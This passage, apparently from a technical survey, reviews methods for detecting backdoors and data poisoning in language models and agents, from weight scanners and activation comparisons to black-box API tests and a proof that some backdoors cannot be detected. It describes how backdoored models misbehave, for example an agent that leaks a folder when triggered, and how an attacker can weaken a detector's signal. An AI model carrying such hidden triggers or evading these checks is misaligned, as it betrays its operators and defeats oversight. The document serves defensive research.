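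The leakage step also depends on where the poison entered. The scanner feeds the model the text that came just before each poisoned prompt in fine-tuning. Web documents like those Hu and colleagues poisoned don't begin with a chat template, and the models in that study were then trained at length on clean data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, so their detection rate does not apply to poisoned pretraining data.

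### Searching for the output with BAIT

BAIT (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) reconstructs a backdoor's target output rather than its trigger. Each token in a fixed, planted response depends strongly on the tokens before it, so a backdoored model given the first token tends to produce the rest with high probability, even without the trigger. BAIT tries the tokens of the vocabulary as possible beginnings, lets the model continue from each, and computes a "Q-score" from the probabilities of the tokens that follow. A second language model then judges whether the highest-scoring text looks suspicious.

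In the re-test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT did worse than in its original paper. It often returned a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so the result depended heavily on the judge. A judge will flag "I HATE YOU" as suspicious but may miss a plausible sentence with one false figure. BAIT's running time also grows with vocabulary size, which may be why it did not finish on Gemma, the smallest model in the test.

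The comparison is somewhat rough. BAIT's reported rates do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or twelve, though they would fit seven and thirteen. The team comparing the methods had also built one of them and tuned it on these tasks. Still, BAIT only works when the target is a fixed text, which rules out insecure code and most of what an attacker would want from an agent. A command to copy a folder has a different folder name and address each time. (ICLScan, the other method in the re-test, needs no weights but has to know the target in advance.)

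### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Other methods examine activations. For every token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. If the model has detected a trigger, those numbers should show some sign of it before the model outputs its first word.

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for signs of a backdoor in a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that probes trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts could accurately detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

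Screening with a probe is difficult because the activations look normal if the tester's prompts never include the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to this whole group of methods because a screener does not have prompts that trigger the backdoor. A probe seems better suited to monitoring a deployed agent, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

Sparse autoencoders break activations into a larger number of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained autoencoders on the difference between two models, a clean base model and a fine-tuned copy with a backdoor. For activations $a$, the input was

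$$\Delta a = a_{\text{fine-tuned}}-a_{\text{base}}$$

Subtracting the base model's weights removes most of what the two models have in common, which should make the backdoor easier to see. The backdoored model had 360 million parameters and wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Kumar scored each feature by how well its strongest responses matched the triggered prompts. The best feature scored 0.40 out of 1, with no false alarms, while a method that analysed the two models' activations side by side scored about 0.01 at the same layer. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, and 500 prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only 125 of the 500. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold determines these figures once a feature's strongest responses all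 fall on triggered prompts.

But Kumar picked the best feature out of as many as 30,720 by using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and a screener has no such labels. The experiment shows that the backdoor left a clear mark in the difference between the two models, but not how to recognise that mark without knowing the trigger.

These tools may be more useful after a scanner has found a trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed phrase makes English text continue in French or German. They found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, then removed them to test whether they controlled the behaviour. Removing features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network rarely stopped the switch of language, even though those features responded reliably to the trigger.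 Some features in the residual stream did control it, and in one set of runs, removing such features lowered the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points. Switching to German was much harder to control.

Earlier work on the same French trigger, which Antoun and colleagues cite, found that its signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes missed. So a probe that detects nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, even when the input contains the trigger. Deleting the feature that best detects a trigger may also fail to disable the backdoor. This fits the conclusion of Reese and colleagues that nobody can yet remove a trojan with certainty and keep the model's normal performance intact.

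### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

The trouble with the probe and the autoencoder experiments is that somebody already had the trigger. In September, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, described a way to compare activations without it. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts:

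$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{anchor}(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $X$ is the set of ordinary prompts, $h_l(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the anchor's weights. The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden rule.

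The two models then read a much more varied set of prompts, and the screener looks for those on which they disagree. One of the two measures of disagreement adds up the differences in direction across layers:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rangle}{\|h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\|}\right)$$

The models disagreed on prompts close to the trigger as well as on the trigger itself, so a screener can get near the trigger without guessing it. In one test, the team trained a model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the one that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first. For a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, phrases about being deployed ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.

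In another test, closer to the finance office's problem, the model gave slanted political advice only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming an official role each ranked in the top 5%, although neither alone reliably produced the behaviour. If a trigger combined two ordinary subjects, prompts about each one might also rank highly.

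However, the top 5% of 518 groups is about 26 groups, and every model has a top 5%, including a clean one. The method only ranks the groups, so a person has to decide whether anything near the top is strange. In the government example, that person would have had to connect two themes among about two dozen. Haselhorst and colleagues also added by hand a few groups that they knew were close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less certain for rarer subjects.

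The method does poorly when the trigger is a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Two of the suspect models had such a trigger, which made them comply with any harmful request. Their top groups were all requests for dangerous help, which correctly suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the trigger. The results also depend on the choice of anchor. When the team used a Llama model as the anchor for a Qwen suspect, backdoored prompts still stood out, but few or no relevant groups reached the top ten. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

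Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with an added penalty for differing from the anchor, and concluded that an attacker cannot hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. But at the lightest penalty, one version still worked on 48% of triggered prompts while the telltale group fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. That version also misfired on 8% of prompts without the trigger, which might give it away. Still, a backdoor that works about half the time could be enough for an attacker who needs an agent to leak a folder only once.

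### A test of the leakage premise

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same Harry Potter model to test whether a backdoored model reveals its training examples. They had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt and used another language model to look for anything related to the backdoor. Only one text was related, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

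This result is a reason for caution about Microsoft's scanner, but it does not test the scanner directly. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled at one setting and stopped after 30 tokens, while the scanner uses 510 different runs. Their trigger appeared in about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. It was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. Any of these differences could explain the gap in results, and they were not tested separately.

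The two methods may work well together. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by how much the suspect and the trained anchor differed on them, the Harry Potter question came second, and the first and third texts were meaningless numbers. A screener could therefore generate a large pool of texts from the suspect, rank them this way and read only the top few. The team has not yet tried this on a larger scale.

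### Does the screener need to know the attacker's aim?

Microsoft says its scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wanted. They give two reasons.

One difficulty with scanning weights for backdoors is that every language model has many conditional behaviours. For example, if a user begins a message with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. This is harmless, but mechanically it is much like a backdoor. A search for conditional behaviour in general would therefore return many false positives.

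The other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. They call a backdoor "good" if the model keeps its abilities and otherwise behaves reasonably, since a model that failed an ordinary audit would never be deployed. They argue that without a trace, the defender has to know what to look for.

They then gave the defender that knowledge and found that the search was still hard. They backdoored several hundred models, and the post reports on versions of six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The defender had the weights and knew the trigger's effect, but did not have the training data.

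Their first search used GCG, a standard method that follows the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes most affect the output) to build a string that produces the unwanted behaviour. The strings it found worked, but they were ordinary jailbreaks. A variant that also rewarded strings for disturbing the model's "refusal direction", the pattern of activation associated with refusing, found stronger jailbreaks. Both searches recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

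A third method used curvature, or how the gradients change. The team guessed that a planted trigger disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them, while a jailbreak only weakens the refusal. Scanning the vocabulary for tokens that cause this disconnection recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

Simply trying tokens worked better than one might expect. The team tested a prepared list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger had a high success rate in most of the poisoned models. But so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one Qwen model, the real trigger ranked only in the middle. The refusal direction did not help detect backdoors either, since it looked almost the same in clean and backdoored models. *ToxScreen* (2026), which appears to be the full paper from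 the same project, confirms this and reports that a backdoor's internal direction often does not match the direction for the behaviour it produces.

The 42% and Microsoft's 36 out of 41 measure different things. Hughes and colleagues counted a success only when they recovered the planted trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues accepted any string that produced the behaviour. Under Microsoft's rule, the jailbreaks found by GCG would have counted as detections, but clean models can also be jailbroken, so there would have been false positives. A working trigger's value as evidence depends on whether clean models ever show the same behaviour. For example, no clean model answers every question with "I HATE YOU", so any input that makes a model do this is good evidence of a backdoor.

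Bullwinkel and colleagues also use more knowledge of the target than their claim suggests. They use none in the leakage and recurring-string steps, but for reconstruction they weight entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for the fixed output, and the reverse for insecure code. Classification depends on the target even more, because it uses the similarity score for one task and CodeQL for the other. They say that others could design scores for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of each behaviour first.

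*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with whatever the user suggested when the trigger is present. The triggered replies still differ from question to question, so the trigger would hardly change how similar they are to one another, and there is no code for CodeQL to check. Microsoft's scanner might well therefore have this trigger among its ten candidates and still pass the model.

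Hughes and colleagues overstate the case, though, when they say that defence is impossible without knowing the attacker's aim. Microsoft's similarity score can be computed without knowing the target phrase "I HATE YOU", by assuming only that the model would give the same reply to everything. Haselhorst and colleagues found suspicious subjects without any assumption about the target. Their results, and the leaked triggers in Microsoft's tests, are also evidence against the claim that a backdoor leaves no trace.

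These backdoors were arguably crude. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning changed their models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points, so it had visible effects even without the trigger. They doubt that anyone would deploy models poisoned in this way. It is unclear whether a more careful attacker could avoid leaving traces, since most of the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers added by quick fine-tuning.

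### Using these scans on a model for an agent

The attacker's aim is easier to work out for an agent, because its tools limit the harm it can do. The finance agent can read mail, look up invoices, save notes and send messages. Its owners can list the outcomes that matter, such as data going to an unknown address, a changed payment detail or a new standing rule in memory. For each outcome, they could write a score to replace Microsoft's last step. They would place each of the ten candidates in an email, run the agent on the same tasks with and without the candidate, and compare the tool calls. Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues report such a test, so its detection rate is unknown.

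The candidates may be the weaker part, because Microsoft's scanner looks for unbroken strings of up to ten tokens. The triggers in Back-Reveal were combinations of ordinary subject words, which might appear far apart and in a different order each time. The scanner could extract whole poisoned examples and still miss the right combination. Ranking prompts by activation differences seems more promising here, provided the test prompts cover the agent's real work. For the finance office, that means including supplier disputes, tax questions and travel claims as well as general conversation, and mixing these subjects within single messages.

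Some triggers may be undetectable by either approach. *ToxScreen* describes triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation as the most dangerous in practice, because they don't consist of a few tokens. A backdoored agent might misbehave only when it has permission to send mail and its memory shows that it has been in use for months. A scan that feeds short prompts to a bare model never creates that situation, and the model's files contain neither the permissions nor the memory.

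## Testing a proprietary model through its API

The finance office gets text from its model and perhaps a few token probabilities, but never the weights. It therefore can't inspect attention scores or activations, or run Microsoft's scanner. The remaining checks depend on what the API lets a customer read and set.

| What the API allows | Checks that remain possible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading token probabilities | Searching for a fixed planted reply, as BAIT does; looking for unusually confident passages in the output | Many APIs return only the few most likely tokens, and BAIT also has to write the start of the model's reply |
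| Reading text only | Random and targeted prompts; examples that try to plant another trigger; feeding the output back as input; comparing replies with saved ones | The tester has to recognise the target behaviour in the text |
| Setting the system prompt | Testing under the agent's real instructions; changing the date, company, tools or permissions they mention | The supplier may add hidden instructions of its own |
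| Setting the temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), seed and length | Drawing many replies to one prompt; matching the settings when comparing two models | At temperature zero, repeating a prompt adds almost no information |

Control of the system prompt lets the office test for triggers such as the date. One of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors depended on the year given in the prompt, and running the whole test set under ten different dates costs ten times as much. Repeated sampling matters because some backdoors activate only part of the time. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the harmful command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so a tester who tried each prompt once could easily have missed it.

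### How many inputs a tester would have to try

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a tester can find a single-token trigger in at most 32,000 trials if the backdoor fires reliably, which takes about nine hours at one API call a second. There are about a billion possible two-token triggers and about $3.4\times10^{22}$ five-token triggers. Trying every five-token trigger at a thousand calls a second would take about a trillion years.

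The real difficulty lies somewhere between these figures, because many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random subsets of the five tokens in their "I HATE YOU" trigger. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The team found no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

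Even if any three tokens from a five-token trigger, in their original order, were enough to activate the backdoor, random search would be impractical. There are ten ways to choose the three tokens, so a random three-token string would work about once in 3.3 trillion tries. At a thousand calls a second, that many tries would take about a century. A sweep of single tokens requires few enough calls to be worth running, although Hughes and colleagues found that many tokens in such a sweep merely jailbreak the model.

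The search can be much smaller for triggers made of ordinary subjects. Suppose the finance office lists 200 subjects that come up in its mail. They form 19,900 pairs, and the office could write a test email for each pair. Covering triples is harder because there are about 1.3 million of them. The Back-Reveal triggers were combinations of two or three subject words, so a search like this could have found some of them, but only if the right subjects were on the list.

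The office could also test at random, for example by drawing 3,000 emails from last year's mail. If a fraction $p$ of such emails would set off a backdoor, the chance that none of $n$ independent tests does so is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible after a clean result:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For $n=3{,}000$ the bound is about 0.1%, so the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand emails of this sort would trigger the backdoor. At 500 emails a day, that still allows one leak every two days. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

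The bound also depends on the tester recognising the target behaviour. If the check detects only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and 3,000 prompts made by rewording 50 templates are not.

More importantly, the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. An attacker can choose a phrase that never appeared in last year's mail, and the 3,000 clean results provide no information about how the agent responds to it. Without access to the weights, the methods below all try to do better than random prompting.

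### Planting another trigger

Through in-context learning, a language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that already has a backdoor learns a new one from such examples much more readily than a clean model does.

ICLScan tests a model for backdoors by prompting it. The tester invents a trigger and writes a prompt with many worked examples. Most of the examples have correct answers, but a small share pair the invented trigger with the output the tester suspects an attacker planted. The tester then asks a new question containing the invented trigger. A clean model mostly follows the majority of the examples and answers correctly, while a backdoored model tends to give the suspected output.

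*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) explains that the method flags a model if the invented trigger's success rate exceeds a threshold set just below the share of backdoored examples. The test needs only 10 to 20 queries. If one example in five has the suspected output, four hits in 20 queries are enough to flag the model. With so few queries, a clean model can be flagged by chance. One that followed the invented trigger 10% of the time would get at least four hits in about 13% of such tests.

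Pang and colleagues report that ICLScan's precision (the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor) and detection rate are both close to 1. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues re-tested it, ICLScan detected none of their "I HATE YOU" models until they put that exact phrase into the examples. Even then, it detected only four of the twelve Phi-4-mini models, five of the twelve Llama models and none of the six small DeepSeek models. Their own scanner, which had access to the weights, detected 26 of the same 30 models.

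Although Bullwinkel and colleagues were again testing a rival to their own method, nine detections out of thirty is a poor result, because a fixed phrase that the tester already knows ought to be an easy case. A buyer should not rely on the original figures until somebody else reproduces them.

ICLScan does not need the attacker's trigger or a clean reference model, but it does need the target behaviour. It also cannot handle malicious output that varies between cases, according to Hasan and Hossain, so it would miss the folder-copying agent, as BAIT would.

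### Feeding the model its own output

Hasan and Hossain's own method requires less knowledge. The tester sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's reply back as the next prompt in a new conversation, and repeats this up to ten times. The idea is that the text drifts away from the starting prompt and towards the model's fine-tuning data.

The researchers tested the loop on six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using only the text that the models returned. They had fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of which taught it to answer certain requests with the name of an attack, such as "data exfiltration". They ran the loop from 20 starting prompts on each model, for a total of 120 chains. It produced at least one such answer in 23 chains, spread across five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one of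 the 120 combinations of prompt and model, and that prompt, a message about lost credentials, already resembled a trigger.

A low success rate per chain matters less than it seems, because the tester needs only one success. If each chain succeeds with probability $\pi$ and the chains are independent, the chance of catching the model with $N$ chains is

$$P=1-(1-\pi)^N$$

Llama and Phi-4 each gave one hit in 20 chains. If a model's true hit rate is 5%, 20 chains would catch it 64% of the time, and a tester would need 59 chains to catch it 95% of the time. The sixth model, Gemma, gave no hits in 20 chains, but by the same reasoning as for the 3,000 emails, this only makes a hit rate above about 14% implausible. Gemma might have given a hit with more starting prompts.

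Hasan and Hossain report 92% precision, but the false alarms are more worrying than that sounds. A buyer has to judge whole models, and one of the six clean models failed. Of the 25 chains that raised an alarm, 23 came from backdoored models and two came from the clean version of Llama. A keyword check flagged both Llama chains, one that listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition and one that made up a science-fiction story about a system that monitors people.

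Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms, kept all five detections, and used 60% fewer queries. Hasan and Hossain recommend this, but they chose the cut-off after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new models. Also, the clean models were the original base models. Nobody ran the loop on models fine-tuned on harmless data, though most downloaded models are of this kind.

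When Hasan and Hossain read the chains step by step, they found that the model often started asking what the user needed, then wrote a request of its own that resembled a trigger. That request became the next input and set off the backdoor. The loop seems to work because putting the model's output in place of the user's message gets the model to write user messages, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers, which may not be the case in practice. The method is close to the leakage step in Microsoft's scanner, but it needs only text.

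Hasan and Hossain put the share of poisoned examples in realistic attacks at 1% to 3%, but they did not test their method at that level. Their triggers were plain requests, such as "delete all files" or "show my login credentials", which a tester could have typed without the method. The loop has not yet found a trigger that nobody would think of typing. It also should not be expected to find triggers split between parts of the prompt, such as the system prompt and the user's message, because it never combines those parts.

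The transcripts can be useful even without an alarm. The backdoored models gave shorter, more casual replies than their base models and drifted towards passwords and data whatever the starting subject. One produced a string of 256 repeated digits just before its backdoor fired. The short replies might only reflect the style of the fine-tuning data, but a conversation that moves from a coffee recipe to a request for an API key deserves a closer look.

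### Semantic drift and canary questions

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compare a model's replies with earlier replies known to be safe. A small language model turns each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester averages the embeddings of the safe replies to get a central point $c$, and measures how far a new reply $r$, with embedding $e_r$, lies from it:

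$$d(r)=1-\cos(e_r,c)$$

If this distance is unusually large compared with the spread among the safe replies, the method flags the reply.

The method also uses canaries, simple questions with known answers such as "What is 2+2?". The tester adds two to each prompt and compares each answer with four saved safe answers to the same question. A reply fails this check if its canary answers differ too much from even the closest saved ones. The method flags any reply that fails either check.

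The test used one open model of 8 billion parameters with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It covered 40 replies to five prompts, and the trigger was present for half of the replies. Semantic drift flagged 70% of the triggered replies, the canaries flagged 75%, and the two together flagged 85% with no false alarms.

These figures are weak evidence. They come from only 40 replies by one model, and the team chose its thresholds to maximise the score without describing a separate set of replies to test them on. The paper's counts of true positives and true negatives also appear to be swapped, since the percentages fit a detector that caught 17 of 20 triggered replies and passed all 20 safe ones. Every triggered reply contained the phrase "I hate you", so a reader would have noticed all of them. The team also had the trigger and put it into the prompts; without it, the model would have produced no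 triggered replies to detect.

Comparison with saved replies is still useful when the tester changes one condition at a time. The office could ask the same questions under different dates, company names and permissions, and look for a condition that shifts the answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor could leave the canary answers intact. The invented finance agent would be even harder to detect from its replies, because it writes a good reply while copying the folder. The text would hardly change, so the office also has to compare the tool calls that the model requests.

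The table below summarises what these methods need.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Needs the target behaviour? | Needs a clean reference? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLScan | No | Yes, and the exact phrase in the re-test | No | In the re-test, open models only |
| Output-to-input loops | No | Needs a way to recognise malicious output | No | Six open models treated as closed |
| Semantic drift and canaries | Yes, in the experiment | No, only a change in the replies | No model, but replies known to be safe | One open model treated as closed |

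Detection rates are hard to measure on proprietary models because researchers need models with known backdoors, and they can plant one in a proprietary model only if its supplier offers fine-tuning. The supplier's filters and hidden instructions may also change the results, so a method that works on an open model treated as closed may not work on a commercial service.

### Why BEAT and ConfGuard are not screens

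Some methods need only an API but judge the inputs or outputs of a model already in use. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called BEAT, which looks for triggers that switch off a model's refusals. It uses a probe $p$, a harmful request that the model almost always refuses.

When a user's message $x$ arrives, BEAT samples several replies to the probe alone and several to the probe followed by the message. It keeps only the first few words of each reply, because a refusal normally shows there, and converts them into embeddings. It then measures the distance $D$ between the two sets of replies, which is the least total change needed to turn one set into the other. BEAT flags the message if

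$$D\big(M(\cdot\mid p),\,M(\cdot\mid p+x)\big)>\epsilon$$

where $M(\cdot\mid p)$ is the model's distribution of replies to the probe and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. An ordinary message leaves the refusal in place, so the distance is small. A message with the trigger makes the model willing to answer the probe, so the distance is large. The tester does not have to know which harmful answer the attacker wanted, because the refusal disappears in every case.

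Yi and colleagues tested BEAT against eight attacks on two open models and the closed model GPT-3.5-turbo. Its average AUROC was above 99.6%, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. BEAT also detected popular jailbreaks, with an average above 96%.

BEAT cannot screen a model by itself because someone has to supply a message containing the trigger. If the office runs 3,000 ordinary emails through BEAT before release, a backdoored model and a clean one will both refuse the probe. The office could use BEAT to score candidate triggers, but it would have to find them first, and jailbreaks would set off some of the alarms. BEAT would also miss a backdoor that copies folders without changing what the model refuses.

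*ConfGuard*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, monitors the model's output, using a sliding window to track its confidence in each token as it writes. Like the entropy loss in Microsoft's scanner, this method suits backdoors that produce a fixed reply. It needs token probabilities and can detect a planted reply only once the backdoor has fired.

Hasan and Hossain describe another live check, Chain-of-Scrutiny, that needs only text. It prompts the model to reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning conflicts with the final answer. It catches 79% to 95% of triggered inputs, but its false positive rate reaches 60% on mathematical tests. All these checks can protect an agent in use, but a lack of alarms on trigger-free test inputs is not evidence that the model is clean.

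### Checking whether the supplier has changed the model

Even a careful API test applies only to the model that answered at the time. The supplier could later switch to a cheaper quantised copy, fine-tune the model or add a hidden instruction without changing the version name. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes in an open-weight model, provided the tester can run an authentic copy locally.

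The tester takes 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, the tester samples one reply from the API and 100 from the local copy, with the same sampling settings. The local copy then scores every reply. At each position, it ranks all tokens from most to least likely and records the rank of the token actually used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply with many tokens that are unlikely under the local copy gets a high score.

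The tester next finds where the API's reply falls among the 100 local replies:

$$r_i=\frac1m\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{s_i>s_{ij}\}+U_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{s_i=s_{ij}\}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the API's reply to prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the score of the $j$-th local reply, $m$ is 100, and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API is running the same model, its reply comes from the same distribution as the local replies, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. Over many prompts, the values $r_i$ should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

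The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. With the $n$ values sorted so that $r_{(1)}$ is the smallest, it computes

$$\omega^2=\frac{1}{12n}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2$$

The tester concludes that the models differ if identical models would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time. The tester sends each prompt to the API only once, and the prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest supplier has little evidence that an audit is under way.

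Zhu and colleagues also considered suppliers that send only some of the traffic to a substitute. They measured how often the test detected the substitution at each share of traffic from 0% to 100%, and averaged these rates into a score between 0 and 1. Jailbreaking instructions hidden in the system prompt scored 0.86 to 0.90. Copies quantised to 4 bits scored 0.39 to 0.64, and 8-bit copies were nearly undetectable, at 0.05 to 0.13. The test began to detect fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

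On live services, the test detected a difference between the local reference and a Llama model from two commercial providers in 96% and 99% of repeated trials. When the same model ran on another type of graphics card, the figure was 9%. Rounding or different software could cause such a difference, so it does not prove dishonesty. It also does not show that the changed model has a backdoor.

Passing the test is also limited evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a well-hidden one would leave replies to ordinary prompts unchanged. But an attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning will often shift ordinary replies slightly too, and the test might detect that change. Zhu and colleagues did not test backdoored models and have not yet tried their method against a supplier that knows exactly how it works.

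The finance office cannot run the test as described because it has no authentic copy of a closed model. It can only check whether the model has changed since approval. On the day it approves the model, it could save many replies to each of several hundred prompts, along with the settings. Later, it would send the same prompts again and compare the replies with the saved ones.

The office could not compute the original score without the weights, but the reasoning about even spread holds for any fixed score, so it might use a small open model to score both sets of replies. Nobody has measured how well this would work, and it would probably miss some changes that the original score detects. An older test, maximum mean discrepancy, needs only text from both sides and came close to the new test on the 4-bit Llama copy, with 0.63 against the new test's 0.64. Formatting can mislead the older test,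 though. It flagged a Mistral service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply, and it mostly stopped flagging the service once Zhu and colleagues put the space back.

Comparing new replies with saved ones shows only whether the model has changed since approval. If the model already had a backdoor then, it will keep passing for as long as the backdoor stays the same. A legitimate update will also set off an alarm, which the office should treat as a reason to repeat its other checks.

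### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Better prompting cannot fully close this gap. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected with any feasible set of queries. Their theorem covers classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. Most cryptographers accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

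Under that assumption, an attacker who controls how a classifier is built can turn any classifier $f$ into a backdoored version $\tilde f$ with a secret key. Someone with the key can slightly alter any input to get the category they want. For every efficient tester $A$ who can query both versions,

$$\Pr\big[A^{f,\tilde f}\ \text{finds an } x \text{ with } f(x)\neq\tilde f(x)\big]\le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

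Here $\lambda$ sets the length of the key, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $\lambda$. "Efficient" means the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$. So even a tester who can compare against the clean original has practically no chance of finding an input on which the two versions disagree.

The theorem means that no supplier or auditor can truthfully claim that a set of API queries would detect every possible backdoor, at least if the model's builders might be the attackers. The proof covers classifiers, but a language-model agent can act as a classifier, for instance by answering yes or no to each invoice, so there is little reason to expect it to be easier to certify.

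API tests may still be useful against the backdoors an organisation is likely to meet. The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, but it does not estimate how common they are, and it assumes an attacker who can build the model to their own design. An attacker who can only publish poisoned web pages has to rely on training to produce the backdoor, and the result is often crude. Several backdoors in the experiments above responded to fragments of their triggers or appeared after the model had read its own output for a few rounds.

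The result above also applies only to queries. The same paper proves a stronger result, that even full access to the weights does not help, but only for certain simple models built from random features and under a further cryptographic assumption. It therefore does not show that every backdoor in a large language model can be hidden from someone who has the weights. Neither result prevents the office from blocking a harmful action when the trigger arrives. If the mail tool blocks sending folders to unknown addresses, it will do so whether or not anyone could have found the trigger beforehand.

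## What only the supplier of a proprietary model can check

The finance office's supplier has the training data, the weights, the earlier versions of the model and the record of who changed them. The office does not, so it cannot run the checks that need them. It can only ask whether the supplier ran those checks and decide how much to trust the answer.

### Reviewing the training data

A supplier that removes poisoned examples before training doesn't have to look for the backdoor, but the volume of text makes removing them difficult. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, calculate how good a filter would have to be for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. They start from the 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to publish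 a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training text. If it removes 99%, the attacker needs 29 million tokens.

The estimate assumes that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough to plant a backdoor in a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. It is also for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's actions are much harder to poison, so the same filter would probably protect an agent better than estimated. However, Banerjee and Aarne assume for simplicity that the filter never discards clean text. Real filters discard a good deal of it, which makes the model less capable and gives the supplier a reason to filter less strictly.

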